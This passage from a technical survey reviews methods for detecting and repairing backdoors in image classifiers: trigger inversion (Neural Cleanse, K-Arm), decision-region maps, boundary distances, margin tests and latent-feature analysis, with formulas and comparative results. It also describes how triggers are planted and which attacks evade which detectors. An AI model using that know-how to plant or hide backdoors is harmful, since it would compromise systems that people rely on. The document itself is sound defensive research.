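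A later experiment suggests that the method may be more sensitive to trigger size than the 2019 results indicate. In *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, Rah and Cho (2025) tested it on handwritten digits with a white square in the corner, running it 50 times for each size of square. The index was above 2 for a square of 4×4 pixels but below 2 for 8×8 and 16×16. An 8×8 square covers only 8% of the image, whereas Wang and colleagues had detected triggers covering up to 18%. The results may differ partly because Rah and Cho poisoned 3% of the training data, while Wang and colleagues poisoned 10%. Rah and Cho propose an alternative that is less affected by trigger size, but it needs images that already carry the trigger, so it cannot replace a scan with only clean inputs.

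### What does the recovered trigger reveal?

The recovered triggers worked on at least 97.5% of images, so they were as effective as the planted ones. But they were all smaller than the planted triggers, and in the two Trojan Attack models they were also in a different part of the image.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the two triggers worked through the same part of the network. For each trigger, they found the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded to it most strongly, compared with clean images. They divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one list. The result was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the four poisoned models but only 0.10 for Trojan Square and 0.12 for Trojan Watermark. Both triggers still strongly activated the neurons that mattered most to the backdoor, but in the Trojan models each also worked through many neurons that the other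 did not.

To repair the Trojan Square model, Wang and colleagues used the recovered trigger to decide which neurons to disable. After they disabled 30% of the neurons in one layer, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted one still worked on 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair only with the recovered trigger would have wrongly thought it had succeeded. When they instead retrained the model to give the correct label to images with the recovered trigger, the planted trigger's success rate fell to 3.7%.

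One label can also have several triggers. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same traffic-sign label, a single scan found only one. They had to scan and repair the model three times before each of the nine worked on fewer than 5% of images. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a backdoor planted with a single trigger can respond to many patterns that look quite different from it.

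A recovered trigger shows that a particular small change moves most of the tested images into one class. It doesn't show that an attacker used this pattern or that removing it will remove the backdoor. The model may not have been attacked at all, since the search also produces a trigger for every label of a clean model.

### Choosing which label to search next

Searching every label can take too long when a trigger may work on only one source class. A model with N classes requires N searches for triggers that work on every class and N(N − 1) for triggers that work on a single source-target pair, or N² in total. That is 529 searches for 23 classes and a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning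 a 23-class model from the TrojAI programme in 15 hours.

The shorter version of Neural Cleanse saves time by dropping most labels after about ten steps, but the target label may be among those it drops. In an example from Shen and colleagues with 14 labels, the trigger for the target label was still larger than most of the others after ten steps. The shorter version had an average accuracy of only 58% on the TrojAI training models, about half of which had backdoors.

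K-Arm treats the choice of which label to search next as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. In K-Arm, each label or pair of labels is a machine, and a play is one round of optimisation. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on more than 99% of the images, or fails to find one within ten passes through the data.

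After two rounds for every label, K-Arm chooses one label at a time. In 30% of cases the choice is random. Otherwise it picks the label with the highest value of

(first trigger size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size

The first part rewards a trigger that has been shrinking quickly, and the second rewards one that is already small. (The paper's formula has the two sizes in the first part reversed, which would penalise shrinking, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

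Suppose that in 60 seconds the trigger for label P shrinks from 20,000 pixels to 8,000, and the trigger for label Q shrinks from 6,000 to 5,700. P scores 200 for its rate of shrinking and 12.5 for its size, while Q scores 5 and 17.5, so K-Arm continues with P although its trigger is still larger. Later, when progress slows, size matters more. For example, a trigger of 250 pixels scores 400 for size alone. Because some choices are random, a label with a poor start can still get another chance.

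Shen and colleagues followed 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. After the first two optimisation rounds, the target label had the smallest trigger in only 60 to 70% of the models. Even with the better schedule, that figure reached only about 90% by the end.

To make its search faster and more accurate, K-Arm first runs the clean images through the model and drops labels that rarely get a high score. The idea is that poisoning teaches the model to associate ordinary features of many classes with the target label, which slightly raises that label's score even on clean images. For triggers that work on every class, Shen and colleagues keep a label if its score is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the images. In their ImageNet models, this left as few as 20 of the 1,000 labels.

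The other addition checks pairs of labels in both directions. If two traffic signs look alike, a small change can usually turn either into the other, whereas a backdoor usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore prioritizes pairs where the change is much easier in one direction than the other. With this check, its accuracy in TrojAI rounds 2 to 4 rose from 75–80% to 89–91%.

In the first round, which had the simplest models, K-Arm classified 90% of models correctly and took 276 seconds per model on average, while Neural Cleanse classified 72% correctly and took 624 seconds. In the next three rounds, Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds per model, while K-Arm with both additions needed 204 to 341. For all the models tested, it was public whether they had a backdoor. The results exclude backdoors triggered by colour filters, which some competing methods could not handle.

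K-Arm is both faster and more accurate than a method that searches every label thoroughly. Shen and colleagues suggest that the thorough search is less accurate because it exploits natural features of the images to find very small triggers for clean labels too. The gap in trigger size between clean and infected labels then shrinks, and false alarms increase.

K-Arm flags a model if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size, 300 pixels for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet, instead of using the anomaly index. This avoids the problems with two labels or many infected ones because K-Arm judges each trigger by itself, but someone has to choose the size. Shen and colleagues compared possible values on 40 TrojAI models that they knew to be clean or backdoored. Xiang and colleagues object that defenders often have no such models for their task. A limit suited to one image size may also be wrong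 for another.

### Searching without a mask

The mask makes the search harder because the stamping operation multiplies it by the pattern, so the effect of each on the image depends on the other. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the search can therefore get stuck at a trigger that no small adjustment improves, even though a much smaller trigger exists. The search also tends to leave many mask values between 0 and 0.1. These values add little to the measured size, but the trigger often stops working without them.

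For one clean model trained on small photographs, Neural Cleanse produced a trigger that made the model classify planes as dogs. It altered 725 pixels and worked on 66% of test images. Tao and colleagues found one that altered 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

They achieved this by optimising the change to each pixel directly. Each colour value of a pixel has two variables, u for making it brighter and v for making it darker, and the altered image is

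x′ = clip(x + 255·h(u) − 255·h(v)), with h(z) = ½(tanh(z) + 1)

The function h is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The "clip" function keeps the result within the valid range of colours. The size penalty adds up similar curves over all the pixels, instead of mask values. Because h is nearly flat close to 0, a pixel that doesn't help tends to stay unchanged, but it can still change later if that helps the search.

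With two curves, "no change" is at the flat end of both. On a single curve from full darkening to full brightening, it would be in the middle, where the curve is steepest and even a small adjustment of the variable would alter the pixel.

On ImageNet, Tao and colleagues tested eight pairs of classes in a clean model. Their triggers changed a few hundred pixels, while Neural Cleanse's changed more than 25,000, about half the image. Their triggers also worked on an average of 62% of new images, compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse, and took less than half the time to find.

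These comparisons show that the new search is better at finding small triggers, which does not establish that it detects backdoors better. It also finds smaller triggers in clean models, so it improves detection only if the trigger for the target label shrinks more than those for the other labels. When Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm and scanned 300 TrojAI models, accuracy rose by 2% from close to 90%.

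The improvement was clearer for WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly bends the whole image instead of adding a patch. Tao and colleagues applied the anomaly index to four publicly available WaNet models and got these results.

| Model's task | Wang and colleagues' search | Tao and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| Small photographs | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| German traffic signs | 1.61 | 2.59 |
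| Celebrity faces | 1.03 | 3.04 |

At a threshold of 2, the new search found all four backdoors and the original found none. Tao and colleagues think the models had learned simple features of the bent images, such as curly lines, which a small trigger could imitate. A pixel search can therefore sometimes detect a backdoor whose real trigger it cannot represent. But all four models were backdoored, so the test did not measure the rate of false alarms. The index for the small photographs was also only just above the threshold.

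### Looking for triggers that people can wear

Trigger inversion often recovers a scatter of coloured pixels that nobody could wear in front of a face-recognition camera. An attacker would more likely use sunglasses or a hat. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, therefore follow trigger inversion with a search for a real object that resembles the recovered trigger. The method dates from at least 2021, when an image-processing conference accepted the paper.

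They first search for a pattern v that, when added to clean faces, moves them into a suspected target class. The search minimises the average of

ℓ(t, f(x + v)) + λ₁·TV(v) + λ₂·|v|

where |v| is the total size of the changes and TV(v), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The total variation is low for patches of even colour and high for scattered dots, so this penalty favours patterns that look more like objects.

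They then compare the pattern with pictures of sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and false moustaches from the internet. For each accessory, they find the position and size that best match the pattern, paste it onto clean faces at that position and size, and count how many faces the network assigns to the target class. The accessory with the highest count is the most likely trigger. Because of the first search, they don't have to try each accessory in every position and size.

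Raj and colleagues trained 50 face-recognition networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. They searched a collection of similar accessories, such as a different model of red sunglasses, that did not include the triggers themselves. In 74% of cases, the top five results included an accessory of the right type and colour. Without the first search, trying the accessories at many positions and sizes succeeded in 56% of cases. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the collection lowered these figures to 68% and 38%.

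In 92% of the networks, the best accessory worked on more than 80% of faces, so in some networks an accessory of the wrong type or colour also activated the backdoor. The difference was greater in ten networks whose trigger combined two accessories. The method identified the right combination in only two of them, but the combinations it found worked on 89% of faces on average.

The method was less successful at deciding whether a network had a backdoor. Raj and colleagues applied it to ten backdoored and ten clean networks, flagging a network if any accessory moved more than 80% of faces into one class. The ROC-AUC was 0.82, and the method flagged half of the clean networks. They suggest it had found unintended backdoors in those networks, but they still count them as false positives. A clean network that identifies most people in a certain hat as the same person has a real weakness, which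 someone could exploit by wearing the hat, but flagging it is still a mistake if the question is whether an attacker tampered with the network.

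## Can the shortcut be measured without reconstructing a trigger?

Trigger inversion needs the model's gradients, a separate search for each label, and an assumption about what kind of change the trigger makes. Other detectors examine the decision regions instead of reconstructing a trigger. They measure how much space each class takes up, how far inputs lie from the boundary, or how large a margin each class can reach.

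### Drawing a map of the labels

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, draw flat maps of a classifier's decision regions. They start with three clean images, for example a frog, a ship and a dog. Three points define a plane, and every point on this one is a mixture of the three images:

x = x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁)

If a and b are both 0, the point is the frog. If a is ½ and b is 0, the point is an even blend of the frog and the ship. If a is 3, it lies well beyond the ship and exaggerates the differences between the two pictures.

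They lay a 100-by-100 grid of points over the plane, run every point through the model and colour it by its predicted label. They draw 20 maps for each model, which takes 60 clean images and 200,000 predictions. The method uses only the predicted labels, so it also works when the model's scores and weights are secret.

In maps of backdoored models, the areas belonging to the three images shrank, and the target label surrounded them. In some models the target label took up 80 to 90% of the map.

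Su and colleagues measure this with two scores. If p_m is the share of the map with label m, the Rényi entropy is

H = (1/(1 − α)) · log Σ p_m^α, with α = 10

This score is low when one label covers most of the map and high when many labels share it. The other score, the area share, is the total area of the three images' own classes. Here are two made-up maps, drawn through images of a frog, a ship and a dog, where "airplane" is the target label.

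| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 30% | 7% |
| Ship | 20% | 5% |
| Dog | 15% | 3% |
| Cat | 20% | 5% |
| Airplane | 15% | 80% |
| Rényi entropy | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Area share of the three images' classes | 65% | 15% |

For the clean map, the sum of the tenth powers is 0.00000612. Its natural logarithm is −12.0, and dividing by −9 gives an entropy of 1.33. The frog's 30% accounts for 96% of that sum, because the tenth power shrinks smaller shares much more than larger ones. The entropy therefore practically measures the largest area on the map.

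A model counts as suspicious if its average score over the 20 maps falls below a set limit. For CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues set the limits at 0.873 for entropy and 18.4% for area share. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.873 means one label holds about 46% of the map.

The area share has a weakness when the target label is also the class of one of the three images, because the target's growth then raises the score instead of lowering it. With ten classes and randomly chosen images, this happens in about 27% of maps, so averaging over many maps is important.

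### How well do the maps identify backdoored models?

Su and colleagues trained 640 models on four image datasets. For each dataset, they had 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models for each of seven attacks, whose triggers ranged from a visible patch to faint changes that differ from image to image. They compared their scores with the detectors Neural Cleanse, MNTD and *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022). MNTD learns to recognise backdoors from 2,048 models that the defender trains, half of them backdoored. *MM-BD* looks for a class with an unusually large margin. The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC, averaged over the seven attacks.

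| Images and network | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | MM-BD | Entropy | Area share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.768 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| German traffic signs, MobileNet | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.743 | 0.985 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.874 | 0.582 | 0.703 | 0.911 | 0.980 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, vision transformer | 0.872 | 0.527 | 0.207 | 0.879 | 0.944 |

One of the two map scores had the best average in every row, but neither was best against every attack. On CIFAR-10, the entropy score fell to 0.762 and the area-share score to 0.747 against an attack that reduces the number of colours in the picture, while MM-BD reached 0.805.

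Some of the highest scores came from models too inaccurate for any buyer to accept. Models made with the LIRA attack were only 12.9% accurate on clean traffic signs, 15.8% on CIFAR-100 and 64.8% on CIFAR-10. A network that gets most clean images wrong can easily produce a strange map. Still, leaving out LIRA on these three datasets lowers the averages by no more than 0.02.

The method is fast because the number of maps doesn't depend on the number of labels. Checking a CIFAR-100 model took 36 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for Neural Cleanse. The method also worked when a patch trigger affected only one source class, with a ROC-AUC of 0.829 for entropy and 0.862 for area share. When each of the ten classes had its own target, no single label dominated the map, and entropy did worse than guessing, at 0.423, while area share still reached 0.746.

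Su and colleagues also applied fixed thresholds to models from BackdoorBench, a public collection, and correctly classified 87.5% of the models for CIFAR-10, 93.75% for traffic signs and 100% for CIFAR-100. These figures probably come from very few models, since 93.75% is 15 out of 16. The thresholds were derived from models already known to be clean or backdoored. They also varied widely, from 0.873 to 2.040 for entropy, so a buyer with a new task would have to find a new threshold.

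### What do the maps show near real images?

Su and colleagues suggest that the shortcut may cause these patterns, because a small change to a clean image is enough to reach the target class. But only a small part of each map covers the area around the images. The maps extend beyond the three images by an expansion factor of 5, so the triangle between the images fills at most 2% of the map. Much of the rest consists of impossible pictures, whose pixel values fall outside the valid range. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the frog image and 0.6 in the ship image, its brightness reaches 2.6 at a point beyond the ship by five times the distance between the two images, although the maximum is 1.

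The wide view matters for detection. Su and colleagues compared expansion factors of 3, 5 and 8 and found that the anomalies from three of the seven attacks appeared only over a larger range. For these attacks at least, the maps show how the model behaves far from real data.

In the toy example with four trigger pixels, the map would not show the backdoor. Those pixels are blank in every clean image, and any mixture of blank pixels is also blank, so the trigger appears nowhere on the plane. In photographs, the corner pixels do vary, and exaggerating the difference between two photographs can push them to extremes that might resemble a trigger. Poisoning might also teach a network to give the target label to any input that looks odd. Either effect could explain the maps without clean images being close to the target class.

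WaNet, the attack that slightly bends the image, is a counterexample. The area share was larger in WaNet models than in clean models. Su and colleagues suggest this may be because the attack makes predictions on clean images more robust. Yet Tao and colleagues had found an unusually small trigger in all four WaNet models they scanned, so a model can have a shortcut without producing the expected map.

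The maps are somewhat connected to the backdoor, since the label that dominates them is usually the target. To test whether this connection comes from the shortcut, one could compare the target's area with the size of its smallest trigger across many models, and score only the part of the map near the images.

### Measuring an input's distance from the boundary

*MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) measures how far individual inputs lie from the decision boundary. Like STRIP, it is an input filter, so it evaluates inputs rather than the model.

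They first compared the certified radius of clean and triggered images, which is the radius of the largest ball around an input in which the predicted label stays the same. They estimated it by adding random noise. On CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.015 for clean images and between 0.308 and 0.893 for triggered images, depending on which of six triggers was used. Across five datasets, triggered images had the larger average in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was a faint trigger on traffic signs, where the average was 0.239 for triggered images and 0.308 for clean ones. Several averages were exactly 0.893 with almost no spread, probably because that was the largest radius the procedure could register.

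Estimating this radius is slow, so the filter instead looks for the smallest adversarial change that alters the input's label. With access to the model's gradients, it follows them towards the boundary. Otherwise it uses an attack that needs only predicted labels. It does the same for 500 clean images, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their distances, and flags an input at distance δ if

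|δ − μ| > ασ

The user chooses α according to how many false alarms are acceptable. If the clean distances follow a bell curve, α = 1.44 gives a false alarm rate of 15%. With a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the filter would flag any distance above 0.79 or below 0.21.

The best version with gradients caught at least 92.8% of triggered CIFAR-100 images for every trigger, with false alarms on at most 6% of clean images. It was less reliable on other datasets. With a white square as the trigger, it caught 70.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images but only 4.4% of triggered flower pictures, and it wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean flower pictures. Rajabi and colleagues attribute the poor detection on flower pictures to the white flowers in that dataset, which make a white square hard to distinguish. On spoken commands, the filter wrongly flagged at least 20% of clean recordings.

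### Can clean images be close to the target class if triggered images are far from the boundary?

If a shortcut puts clean images close to the target class, one might expect triggered images to be close to the boundary too, because the trigger is small. Up to a point this is true. The straight line from a clean image to its triggered copy must cross the boundary somewhere. If the trigger moves the image by a distance |T|, and d is an image's distance from its nearest boundary, then

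d(clean) + d(triggered) ≤ |T|

The two distances cannot both be large, but they can be very unequal. Suppose |T| is 3 and the line from the clean image crosses the boundary after 0.5. The clean image is then at most 0.5 from the boundary, while its triggered copy can be up to 2.5 away. A trigger that is stronger than it needs to be, as in the toy example, carries the image well past the boundary.

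The distance measured for a clean image is also usually the distance to a class other than the target. A picture of a cat may be very close to the dog region but further from the target. The shortcut leads only to the target, and random noise is unlikely to reveal it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so only about 1/55 of the noise's length typically lies in any one direction, including the trigger's.

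Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BURN*, made measurements that support this account. They used a boundary attack, which looks for the nearest point where an input's label changes. In a linear classifier, the distance from an input with predicted label j to the boundary with class k is

|f_k(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖w_k − w_j‖

The distance to the boundary is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by how fast the gap changes as the input moves. If the gap is 6 points and closes by 3 points per unit of distance, the boundary is 2 units away. In a neural network, the rate varies with the input, so the attack uses gradients to estimate it, takes a step towards the nearest class, and repeats until the label changes.

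They tested 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images on each dataset, using seven attacks. These are the average distances.

| Dataset | Clean images | Poisoned images, depending on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.858 to 2.812 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.261 | 0.631 to 3.693 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.472 | 1.907 to 4.809 |

On CIFAR-10, they also recorded the new labels. They report that clean images moved into all classes about equally often, so the nearest boundary did not usually lead to the target class. Between 90 and 96% of the poisoned images, depending on their original class, went back to their correct label. The shortest way out of the target region therefore usually led back to the original class, as one would expect if the attack was undoing part of the trigger.

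### Using the distance to repair a model

BURN uses this result to repair a backdoored model. It ranks the training examples by their distance from the boundary and treats the furthest 0.5% as poisoned. It then relabels each of these with the class found by the boundary attack, which is usually the correct one, and retrains the model on them. This method needs the poisoned training data, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have.

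Over 20 further rounds, BURN compares the repaired model's outputs with those of the original. The two models should give similar outputs on clean examples but not on poisoned ones. BURN combines this difference with the boundary distance and gives the difference more weight in later rounds. By the last round it relabels the 1% of examples that look most suspicious, and it trains on the 5% that look cleanest so that the model keeps its accuracy.

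On CIFAR-100, the distance alone separated poisoned from clean examples with a ROC-AUC of 0.799 to 0.9999, depending on the attack. One round of retraining on 30 relabelled examples cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 90.67% to 12.29%, and that of a picture blended into the whole image from 99.46% to 3.20%. The models' accuracy also fell, from 65.4% to 63.3% for the patch and from 69.1% to 63.7% for the blended picture. Su and colleagues call this complete neutralisation, which is too strong because the patch still worked on about one image in eight.

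The BURN paper acknowledges that its repair depends on finding the poisoned examples accurately. Its experiments poisoned 10% of the data, which makes those examples easier to find. In a set of 50,000 images, BURN would relabel 250 in its first step. If an attacker had poisoned only 50, at least 200 of the 250 would be clean and would probably get wrong labels.

### How large can a class's margin get?

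MM-BD needs neither training data nor clean images. For each class c, Wang, Xiang and colleagues search for the input that gives that class its largest possible margin:

r_c = max over all valid x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

Here g_c is the model's score for class c before conversion to probabilities. The search allows any valid combination of pixel values, most of which show nothing recognizable. It starts from an image of random pixels, adjusts them step by step to increase the margin, and stops when the margin no longer improves. MM-BD repeats this from 30 random starts and keeps the largest margin.

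The next step is to see whether one class has a much larger maximum than the others. Unlike the anomaly index, the test fits a skewed bell curve, called a gamma distribution, to all the maxima except the largest. If H₀ is the probability that an ordinary class stays below the largest value, and K is the number of classes, the p-value is

1 − H₀^(K−1)

MM-BD flags the model if this is below 0.05. The exponent is needed because, among many classes, one is likely to have a fairly large maximum by chance. With ten classes, MM-BD flags the model only if an ordinary class would exceed the largest value less than 0.6% of the time.

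Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target class to have this unusually large maximum because the network overfits to the trigger, which is the same in every poisoned image. This raises the target's score and lowers the others. They illustrate this with a linear classifier that fits every training example with a margin of at least τ. Suppose adding the trigger v to a clean image of class s moves it to the target t. The image must first score at least τ higher for s than for t, and then at least τ higher for t than for s. The trigger must therefore shift the gap by at least 2τ:

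w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ

This lower bound on the trigger's effect doesn't prove that the target class has the largest maximum margin, because other classes may reach margins far above τ somewhere in input space. In the toy example, the trigger shifts the gap by 6 points. If a class without a trigger could reach a margin of 70, an extra 6 would be hard to notice. MM-BD works only if the extra margin is large compared with the normal differences between classes, which has to be tested by experiment.

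MM-BD usually detected the backdoor in its developers' own experiments. They trained 30 CIFAR-10 models for each of ten combinations of trigger and source classes, and counted a detection only if MM-BD also identified the right target. It succeeded for 90 to 100% of the models whose trigger worked on every other class, and for 77 to 90% of those whose trigger worked on only one. It wrongly flagged 4 of 30 clean models, or 13%, compared with a nominal 5%. The scan took 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. In a further test, MM-BD detected all ten WaNet models. It was also tested on attacks that poisoned only images of the target class and kept their labels. It caught one model in ten when the trigger worked 11% of the time, and all ten when it worked 94% of the time.

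Su and colleagues report much worse results for MM-BD in *Model X-ray*. On CIFAR-10, its ROC-AUC was 0.081 for patch triggers that affect only one source class, although Wang, Xiang and colleagues had used it to detect most such models. With the vision transformer, its average was 0.207. Both figures are far below 0.5, so MM-BD tended to rate clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones in these tests. Su and colleagues say only that MM-BD performs worse on larger networks, which cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result.

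There is also some doubt about why the method works. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the large margins partly to unusually strong activations inside the network, and they developed a repair that caps every neuron's activation. The repair reduced the success rate of four kinds of trigger from above 90% to about 12% or less, using 20 clean images per class to set the caps. It failed on a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image, which still worked more than 99% of the time. This trigger produced activations only slightly stronger than those of clean images, yet MM-BD detected 87 to 90% of the models that contained it. At least for this trigger, the large margin seems to come from something other than a few extreme activations.

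## Does the shortcut leave a trace inside the network?

A search that measures a trigger by the number of pixels it changes has trouble finding triggers that alter the whole picture, such as WaNet's slight warp or a colour filter, because they count as very large.

Inside the network, the same change may be small, or at least regular. The last layer receives only the latent features, of which ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512. If f(x) is the list of latent features for a clean image x, and x̂ is the same image with the trigger, then

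f(x̂) = f(x) + δ

where δ is the shift that the trigger causes. Since the last layer has to give all triggered images the same label, the earlier layers must turn many different bent pictures into shifts with a similar effect. A detector can search for that shift, or for signs that the neurons and weights have adapted to it.

### Searching for a trigger in another space

FeatureRE (2022) is a form of trigger inversion that looks for regularity in the latent features instead of a small patch. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two observations behind it: a flat surface can separate the latent features of triggered images from those of clean images, and the activations that represent the backdoor are at right angles to the others.

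Suppose ten of the 512 latent features always take the same values when the trigger is present, while the other 502 still depend on the image. All the points with those ten values form a flat slice through the latent space, which researchers call a hyperplane. FeatureRE searches for a change to images that moves them onto such a slice and gives them the suspected label. A warped image can meet this condition as easily as an image with a patch. FeatureRE then classifies the model by how often the recovered trigger works, whereas Neural Cleanse uses the trigger's size.

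UNICORN extends the idea to other spaces. It learns a reversible function φ that converts an image into a different set of numbers, stamps the trigger there, and converts the result back into an image:

T(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p)

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary stamping operation. Other choices of φ can turn more complicated triggers into simple stamps. For example, a sepia filter changes every pixel, but if φ separates each pixel's brightness from its hue, the filter mostly replaces the hues with one fixed value and leaves the brightness alone.

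FeatureRE did poorly when Yu, Yin and colleagues tested it on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026). The triggers included patches, bent images and faint changes specific to each image. FeatureRE found 44% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 12% of the clean ones, close to the results for Neural Cleanse (47% and 15%). It took more than three hours per model on average. The researchers were also testing a competing detector of their own, but they used the official code and adjusted the thresholds for each combination of dataset and network.

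Xu and colleagues suggest one reason why such methods fail. Detectors that search latent features work only if the backdoor stands out in those features, but the latent features of images with a simple patch can be quite similar to those of clean images. A method designed to catch subtle triggers may therefore miss simple patches, which are the oldest and most visible kind of trigger.

### Disturbing the neurons

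Xu and colleagues' detector, BAN, disturbs the network instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers that can differ between neurons (this δ is unrelated to the trigger's shift). For example, a δ of 0.1 turns weights of 2 and −1 into 2.2 and −1.1. BAN uses optimisation to find the values of δ and ξ, within a fixed limit, that cause the most errors on clean images.

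These errors are spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model many of them go to the target label. Xu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing ordinary neurons from backdoor neurons, which form a shortcut from the trigger to the target label. Disturbing the backdoor neurons can set off the backdoor even without the trigger.

The result varied from one search to the next, so BAN adds a second step. It looks for a mask m over the latent features that minimises

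ℓ(y, f_L(g(x) ⊙ m)) − ℓ(y, f_L(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m))) + λ|m|

where g(x) are the latent features of a clean image, f_L is the last layer and y is the correct label. The features inside the mask should be enough for a correct prediction, and the features outside it should lead to a wrong one. BAN passes only the features outside the mask from the disturbed network to the last layer, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one label.

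Without the size penalty λ|m|, the mask could include every feature, leaving nothing outside it, where the backdoor is supposed to be. An earlier method, BTI-DBF, used the same formula without the penalty. Xu and colleagues found that BTI-DBF could miss patch backdoors for this reason, and that adding the penalty fixed the problem. They report that BAN detects 9.99% more backdoors than BTI-DBF and runs 1.37 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as fast on a set of 200 ImageNet classes.

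BAN relates to the boundary shortcut because changing the weights moves the decision boundary. If the boundary of the target class is close to clean images, a small weight change can move it past them, which has the same effect on the prediction as moving the images across the boundary.

### The smallest shift in latent features

The method of Iwahana and colleagues measures the distance to each class directly. For each class k, it finds the smallest single shift s in latent features that moves every clean image in a reference set into that class. This is much easier than the equivalent search in pixels, since the last layer only takes weighted sums. The problem is to minimise ½‖s‖² on the condition that

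(w_k − w_j)·(s + f(x_i)) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image x_i

where w_k and w_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes. The problem has one best solution, which standard software can find reliably, whereas a pixel search can get stuck at a poor one.

Suppose class k has only one rival class, and three images score 2, 3 and 5 points lower for k than for the rival. If a step of length 1 in the best direction narrows the gap by 2 points, the third image needs a shift of length 2.5, which is also enough for the other two. For each rival class, only the image with the largest gap matters, so with 2,500 images and ten classes, 22,500 conditions reduce to nine. A drawback is that one unusual image can increase the required shift, whereas Neural Cleanse lets a trigger fail on up to 1% of images. The published condition also omits the last layer's biases, although they affect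 the prediction.

Iwahana and colleagues then convert the size of each shift to a z-score by subtracting the average size and dividing by the standard deviation. They flag a class if its z-score is below a threshold. In each of their backdoored ResNet-18 models, the target class had the lowest z-score.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.48 | −1.52 | −2.45 |
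| Patch trigger | −2.35 | −2.77 | −6.39 |
| Blended picture | −2.60 | −2.99 | −5.36 |
| WaNet | −2.91 | −3.88 | −6.43 |
| Threshold | −2.0 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

The target class also had a z-score below the threshold on every dataset under three other attacks. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, no other class had a z-score below −0.55. When the researchers planted the backdoor in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, the target class's z-score was generally below −2.0.

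WaNet, which the original pixel search missed, was one of the easiest attacks to detect. Its z-score on CIFAR-10 was −2.91, close to the lowest possible value. With C classes, a z-score calculated this way cannot fall below −√(C − 1), because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. The limit is −3 for ten classes, so WaNet's score means that the other nine classes needed shifts of nearly equal size. The limit is about −6.5 for the 43 traffic signs and −14.1 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

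These measurements show that the target class can be the easiest to reach in latent features, at least for these attacks. They are much weaker evidence about false alarms, since the table has only one clean model for each dataset. The threshold also had to differ between datasets, because at −2.0 the method would have flagged the clean Tiny ImageNet model.

The method is mainly meant to repair models, and the repairs provide further evidence. Iwahana and colleagues added the shift for the target class to the latent features of clean images and retrained each model to keep labeling those images correctly. Although the retraining used no real triggers, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. The patch trigger was the hardest to remove and still worked on 10.9% of images. The calculated shift also closely matched the average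 change that the real trigger caused in each latent feature, so it seems to move images toward the target class in much the same way as the backdoor.

### Neurons that fire together

A trigger can also affect how neurons in distant layers relate to each other. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) drew on the neuroscience saying that neurons that fire together wire together. They treated two neurons as connected if their activations rose and fell together, even if no weight linked them directly.

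They run a set of images through the network and record every neuron's activation for each image. For each pair of neurons, they calculate the correlation ρ between the two lists of activations and define the distance between the neurons as 1 − ρ. Neurons whose activations are perfectly correlated have a distance of 0, and neurons whose activations are uncorrelated have a distance of 1.

The method then builds a graph from these distances by drawing a line between every pair of neurons whose distance is at most a threshold t. As t increases, more lines appear, separate groups of neurons merge, and closed loops can form. The method fills in a triangle when all three of its sides are present, and a loop disappears once filled triangles cover it.

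Here is a made-up example with four neurons, A, B, C and D.

| Pair | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
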